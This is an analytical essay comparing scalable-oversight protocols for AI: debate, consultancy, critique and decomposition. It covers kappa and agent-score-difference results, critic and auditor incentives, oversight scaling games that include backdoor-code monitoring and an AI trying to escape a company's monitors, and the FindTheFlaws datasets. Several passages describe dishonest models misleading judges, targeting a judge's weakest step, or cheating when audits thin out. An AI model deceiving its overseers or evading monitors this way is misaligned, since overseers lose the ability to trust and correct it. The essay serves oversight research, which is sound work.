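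The score was Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. With Claude Opus 4.8 and 116 criteria, the separate calls scored 0.789 and the single call scored 0.604. Giving the single call the larger budget did not help (0.598). On legal documents the gap was much smaller (0.655 for separate calls and 0.628 for the single call with the full budget). On clinical trials, with only 22 questions per trial, using separate calls helped the weakest judge and made little difference to stronger ones.

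This result supports decomposition, but it doesn't show that smaller pieces are always better. In one comparison, grading criteria in groups of 32 gave a kappa of 0.86, while grading them one at a time gave 0.73 and used about 23 times as many input tokens.

Akinwande and colleagues also added other procedures to the split checklist and scored them all the same way. The table shows gains over the single call with the full budget, for Claude Opus 4.8 on four replication attempts.

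| Procedure | Gain in kappa |
|---|---|
| Split the checklist | +0.098 |
| Split it, argue both sides of each criterion and reconcile disagreements | +0.147 |
| The same, plus cross-examination | +0.146 |

Breaking single criteria into smaller checks gave no benefit or reduced accuracy. On the legal documents, no method did better than plain splitting. Some of the gain from arguing both sides may come from checking more than once. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, arguing both sides and taking a majority vote raised the score by 0.020 over plain splitting, while repeating the check raised it by 0.011.

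The experiments come close to putting debate and decomposition on one scale, but they only tested opposition in combination with splitting the task. They also used the same model throughout, so they don't show how well a weak judge would do with help from a stronger model. And the checklist was provided in advance, so the models didn't have to decide what to check, which is the hard part of decomposition.

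### Agent score difference

Even with the same solution, judge and budget, accuracy has the weakness described at the start, that deferring to a mostly truthful model scores well. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose agent score difference (ASD) instead. (The project also appeared under the title *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols*.) The formula is:

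ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after a model has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the model has argued for that instead. The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1. If a judge believes an honest model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the score is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29 with natural logarithms.

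ASD compares the model's scores in two runs, one where it is honest and one where it lies. A judge who believes everything gives 1 in both runs, so the ASD is 0, however truthful the model usually is. Using both runs also avoids the choice between assigned and open roles, and is similar to reporting results separately for right and wrong AI answers.

An unaided judge can have an ASD too. If the judge already gives the true answer 0.7 and the false one 0.3, the ASD is 0.85, because a model would score higher by agreeing with the answer the judge favours. If an adviser brings the judge to 0.8 when arguing for the true answer and to 0.6 when arguing for the false one, the ASD falls, even though the judge has become more confident in the true answer when the adviser argues for it. In a simultaneous debate between two copies of a model, the judge sees the same transcript whichever copy counts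 as the agent, so the two probabilities add up to 1 and ASD measures much the same thing as accuracy.

Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 argued, and the Claude models sometimes had a calculator. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, had no calculator.

| Protocol | Average ASD |
|---|---|
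| Judge alone | 1.235 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.229 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.283 to 0.367 |
| Debate (four versions) | 1.366 to 1.423 |

These numbers use a different scale from the 0.29 above. The logarithm of a probability near zero is a very large negative number, so the researchers used Brier scores, which are based on squared errors. For a judge whose two probabilities add up to 1, the Brier version of ASD runs from −2 to 2. Debate did best, but not by much. The scores correspond to an average probability for the right answer of about 0.81 when the judge worked alone and about 0.85 with a simultaneous debate.

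Consultancy's very low score is more striking. Sudhir and colleagues conclude that the chance to ask questions made the judge easier to manipulate, but the consultants also had a different prompt. Debaters and models giving a single argument shared a prompt that told them to expect an opponent. The consultants' prompt told them that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct and that their sole goal was to convince the judge. The results can't separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the prompt.

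### Scoring a critique

Sudhir and colleagues did not test critique assistance or task decomposition. But critique assistance fits their framework fairly easily, because they treat a protocol as any program that calls some models and then gets a probability from the judge. The judge would see a true answer with a critique in one run and a false answer with a critique in the other.

Suppose the judge starts at 0.8 and 0.6, as in the earlier example. The last column uses the paper's Brier formula, which simplifies to 2 × (p(true) − p(false)).

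| What the critic does | p(true) | p(false) | ASD with logarithms | ASD with Brier scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.4 |
| Objects only to the false answer | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.98 | 1.0 |
| Objects to both answers | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.4 |
| Objects only to the true answer | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.18 | −0.2 |

A critic who exposes the false answer more than triples the logarithmic score. If the critic also talks the judge out of the true answer, that gain shrinks by about two thirds.

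The two versions of ASD give different results for the critic who objects to everything. With logarithms, that critic still scores much better than no critic, because the false answer loses half of its credibility and the true one loses less than half. With Brier scores, the critic adds nothing. An experimenter comparing critique with debate would have to choose a version before seeing the results, since critics that invent flaws are common and the choice could determine which protocol scores higher.

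A bigger problem arises if the critic may be dishonest. ASD measures what one model gains by being honest while everything else stays the same. A critic adds a second model whose honesty can vary, so the same protocol can score 0.98 or −0.18 depending on the critic's honesty. The definition doesn't determine which of these is the protocol's score.

One way to predict how the critic will behave is to ask what its rewards would teach it to do. Suppose its reward is the probability the judge gives to the answer being wrong. The critic gets 0.7 for attacking the false answer and 0.4 for leaving it alone, and it gets 0.5 for attacking the true answer and 0.2 for leaving it alone. It therefore learns to attack every answer, and the protocol scores 0.51. If the critic were instead penalized for false objections, the protocol might score 0.98. The score depends on both the protocol and the critic's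 rewards, so an experiment has to specify both.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out what such rewards might look like. In its model, a solver produces answers and an auditor decides which ones to check. The auditor gains reward for catching a bad answer and loses reward for a false alarm, which is any audit of a good answer. It also loses some reward for the effort of every audit.

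Suppose an auditor gains 1 point for catching a wrong answer, loses 0.5 for a false alarm and loses 0.1 for each audit. If the solver is right with probability p, an audit gains 0.9 − 1.5p points on average, which is positive only while p is below 60%. As the solver improves, the auditor has less reason to audit, which makes it easier for the solver to cheat. Agarwal and colleagues respond by adjusting the rewards during training. A critic's behaviour therefore depends on how often the answers are wrong, so protocols can't be fully compared using two fixed runs, one with a true answer and one with a false one.

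### Scoring many sub-answers

With decomposition, the judge reports several probabilities for each solution, and ASD has no rule for combining them. Suppose the judge gives 0.95 to every sound step in the coat problem and 0.7 to the false one. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.81 for a correct solution and 0.60 for the flawed one, so the ASD is 0.31. Averaging the same probabilities gives 0.95 and 0.89, so the ASD is only 0.07.

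It is also less clear what arguing for the false answer means when three of the four steps are true. A dishonest model can choose which step to make false, and would presumably choose the one where the judge is weakest. If the judge gave that step 0.9, the score by multiplication would drop from 0.31 to 0.05. Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work should look at worst-case scores as well as averages, because a single piece of vulnerable code that gets past the judge might cause a disaster. For decomposition, looking at the worst case may be the only fair way to use the measure.

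If one model splits the question and others answer the parts, each model has a separate chance to mislead the judge. The splitter could leave out the question about step 3, even if every question it asks gets an honest answer. ASD would need a separate pair of runs for each role, and somebody would have to decide how to weight the results.

### One rating scale, four different tasks

A shared scale can't make protocols comparable if each one comes with its own task. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, rated models at four games in which an overseer tries to stop a more capable model from getting its way:

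- **Debate:** a judge picks a side after three rounds between two debaters.
- **Mafia:** five villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them.
- **Backdoor Code:** a monitor looks for hidden behaviour that another model has added to a program.
- **Wargames:** a monitor tries to keep a fictional company's AI from escaping, while a third model narrates and decides whether it got out.

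Engels and colleagues used Elo ratings, which come from chess and convert the gap between two players' ratings into a probability of winning. A player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about 9% of the time. They fitted separate ratings for each game and related them to general ability, measured by people's votes on a public website that compares chatbots. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points ahead in general ability. The calculation allows for a chain of overseers, in which each model that passes inspection helps oversee a stronger one.

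| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Elasky and colleagues correctly cite this as a result in which debate had the highest success rate of the protocols tested, but it's no reason to prefer debate. A debate judge who flips a coin is right half the time, as Engels and colleagues point out, so debate's success rate of 51.7% is barely better than guessing.

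They add that random players almost never win the other games, which seems wrong for at least one of them. If every vote in Mafia removed a random player, the villagers would win about 38% of games that open with a day and 47% of those that open with a night, both far above 13.5%. In Backdoor Code, every program that reaches the monitor contains a backdoor, so a monitor that flagged every program would always win, while a debate judge who always chose the same side would be right about half the time.

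The stronger model also plays a different role in each game. In Debate it argues both sides, so the honest side gets stronger too, whereas in Backdoor Code it works only against the overseer. Engels and colleagues write that they were studying how oversight changes with ability, not evaluating any one protocol. Comparisons within a game are more reliable than comparisons between games. In Debate, the debaters' ratings stayed flat as their general ability rose, while judges' ratings improved. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the attackers more than the monitors.

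### Whether the judge found the real flaw

A judge could reject the coat solution for the wrong reason, such as that the shop forgot to pay tax. This would still count as a success under accuracy, macro-F1 and ASD, though the judge would probably accept the next wrong solution that mentioned tax. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) introduces five datasets that can be used to check whether a judge found the actual error. Each contains long solutions or arguments, and for most of the flawed ones, experts recorded where the error is or what is wrong.

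| Dataset | Usable material | Source of the flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | 222 medical questions | GPT-4's own mistakes, explained by clinicians |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 graduate-level science questions | Misleading solutions drafted by GPT-4, most of them revised by experts |
| Modified TheoremQA | 95 problems, largely in mathematics and science | Errors that GPT-4 inserted and the researchers checked |
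| Python650 | 648 programming problems | Bugs that GPT-4 planted and then failed to spot |
| CELS | 452 arguments about law, surgery and Lojban | Arguments by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for both possible answers |

For GPQA Diamond Plus, experts tried to write solutions that would fool a non-expert with time to search the internet, and to include one clear first error that other experts would agree on. At least two experts reviewed every sentence in CELS. Each CELS question comes with arguments for both answers, so the same material could be used for consultancy or a one-round debate.

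In the conference version of *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, in two ways. The models first judged whether a solution was correct or flawed. When it was flawed, another model compared their explanation with the expert's to see whether they had found the same error. The table gives the best model's result on each dataset. "Python arguments" are arguments about whether a program works, and "right for the wrong reason" refers to arguments that reach the correct verdict on the program without identifying its actual error.

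| Dataset | Correct or flawed (F1): best model | Experts | Real flaw found: best model | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 0.80 | – | 69% | 79%* |
| Modified TheoremQA | 0.87 | – | 87% | 91%* |
| Python arguments | 0.97 | 0.89 | 77% | 60% |
| Python arguments, right for the wrong reason | – | – | 40% | 26% |
| CELS, law | 0.90 | 0.91 | 82% | 59% |
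| CELS, Lojban | 0.90 | 0.92 | 87% | 87% |
| CELS, surgery | 0.94 | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |

(*These are not human results. Recchia and colleagues gave o3 both the correct and the flawed solution and asked it to describe the first error.)

F1 and the share of flaws found are different measures, so subtracting one from the other is meaningless, but models can rank differently on them. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the flaw. Two protocols could differ in the same way, and a study that recorded only verdicts would show a tie.

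The hardest cases are arguments that are right for the wrong reason, where even the best model found the real problem only 40% of the time. A judge is in a similar position when a critic rejects a bad program on false grounds. The experts' figure was 26%, so part of the difficulty may be agreeing on what the problem is. Two programmers may describe the same bug differently or find different bugs, so we shouldn't expect any protocol to reach 100%.

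These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would presumably do better. An experimenter would now need an older or smaller model as the judge, or a person without the relevant training.

Each model in *FindTheFlaws* read the material alone, without a critic, an opponent or a split into separate judgments, so the paper doesn't compare protocols. Recchia and colleagues intended the datasets for studies of critique, debate and related methods, and they give an example of a question researchers could settle with the error labels. If debate gets less accurate as questions get harder, judges may be having trouble following the arguments, or debaters may be winning with false objections because real ones are harder to explain. Accuracy alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and training on the verdicts would be much riskier if it's the second.

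An experimenter also has to hold fixed what judges believe about an AI's error rate, which could easily matter as much as the protocol. The medical dataset provides some accidental evidence of this. Partway through its creation, the researchers told the clinicians that the model did badly on these questions. One clinician's agreement with the model then fell from 69% to 58%, while agreement with the answer key rose from 46% to 58%. The other clinicians hardly changed. This is weak evidence because the questions were not the same before and after.

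### Running all four on the same solutions

GPQA Diamond Plus is probably the best starting point for the missing comparison, because it has 191 questions, each with a correct solution and a flawed one whose first error is marked. Each judge would see any given question only once, under a randomly chosen protocol, and all judges would have the same information about how often the solutions are wrong. They would estimate the probability that the solution is correct and, if they doubted it, name the first wrong step.

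- **Direct answering:** the judge sees the solution alone.
- **Consultancy:** a stronger model defends it and answers the judge's questions.
- **Critique assistance:** a stronger model comments on it, without knowing which version it has.
- **Debate:** one model attacks the solution, another defends it, and both can reply.
- **Decomposition:** the judge rates each step separately, and the experimenter multiplies the ratings.

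If verdicts were independent, judging each of the 382 solutions once under each protocol would give the experiment about a 90% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 80% accuracy. Finding the real flaw can be measured only on the 191 flawed solutions, so a difference on that measure would have to be about 12 percentage points to have an 80% chance of being detected. With people as judges, the experiment would need more verdicts, because verdicts from the same person are not independent.

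Decomposition and critique make it easier for a judge to name the flaw without understanding it. In decomposition, a judge who rejects step 3 has automatically located the error, while a judge in a debate has to find it in an argument. With a critique, the judge can copy the critic's objection without checking it. Adding a false objection to some critiques would show how often judges do this, and the attacking side in some debates could be given false objections too.

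The critic and the debaters would also have to be honest in some sessions and dishonest in others, with results reported separately for each. Otherwise the experiment would compare critique by a helpful critic with debate involving a hostile debater. The material also has limits. The GPQA questions have been public since 2023, so a strong model may recognise the answer without following the solution, and most of the solutions are short enough for a critic to point directly at the wrong step. If the theory about shallow tasks is right, critique and debate should perform about equally well on these questions.
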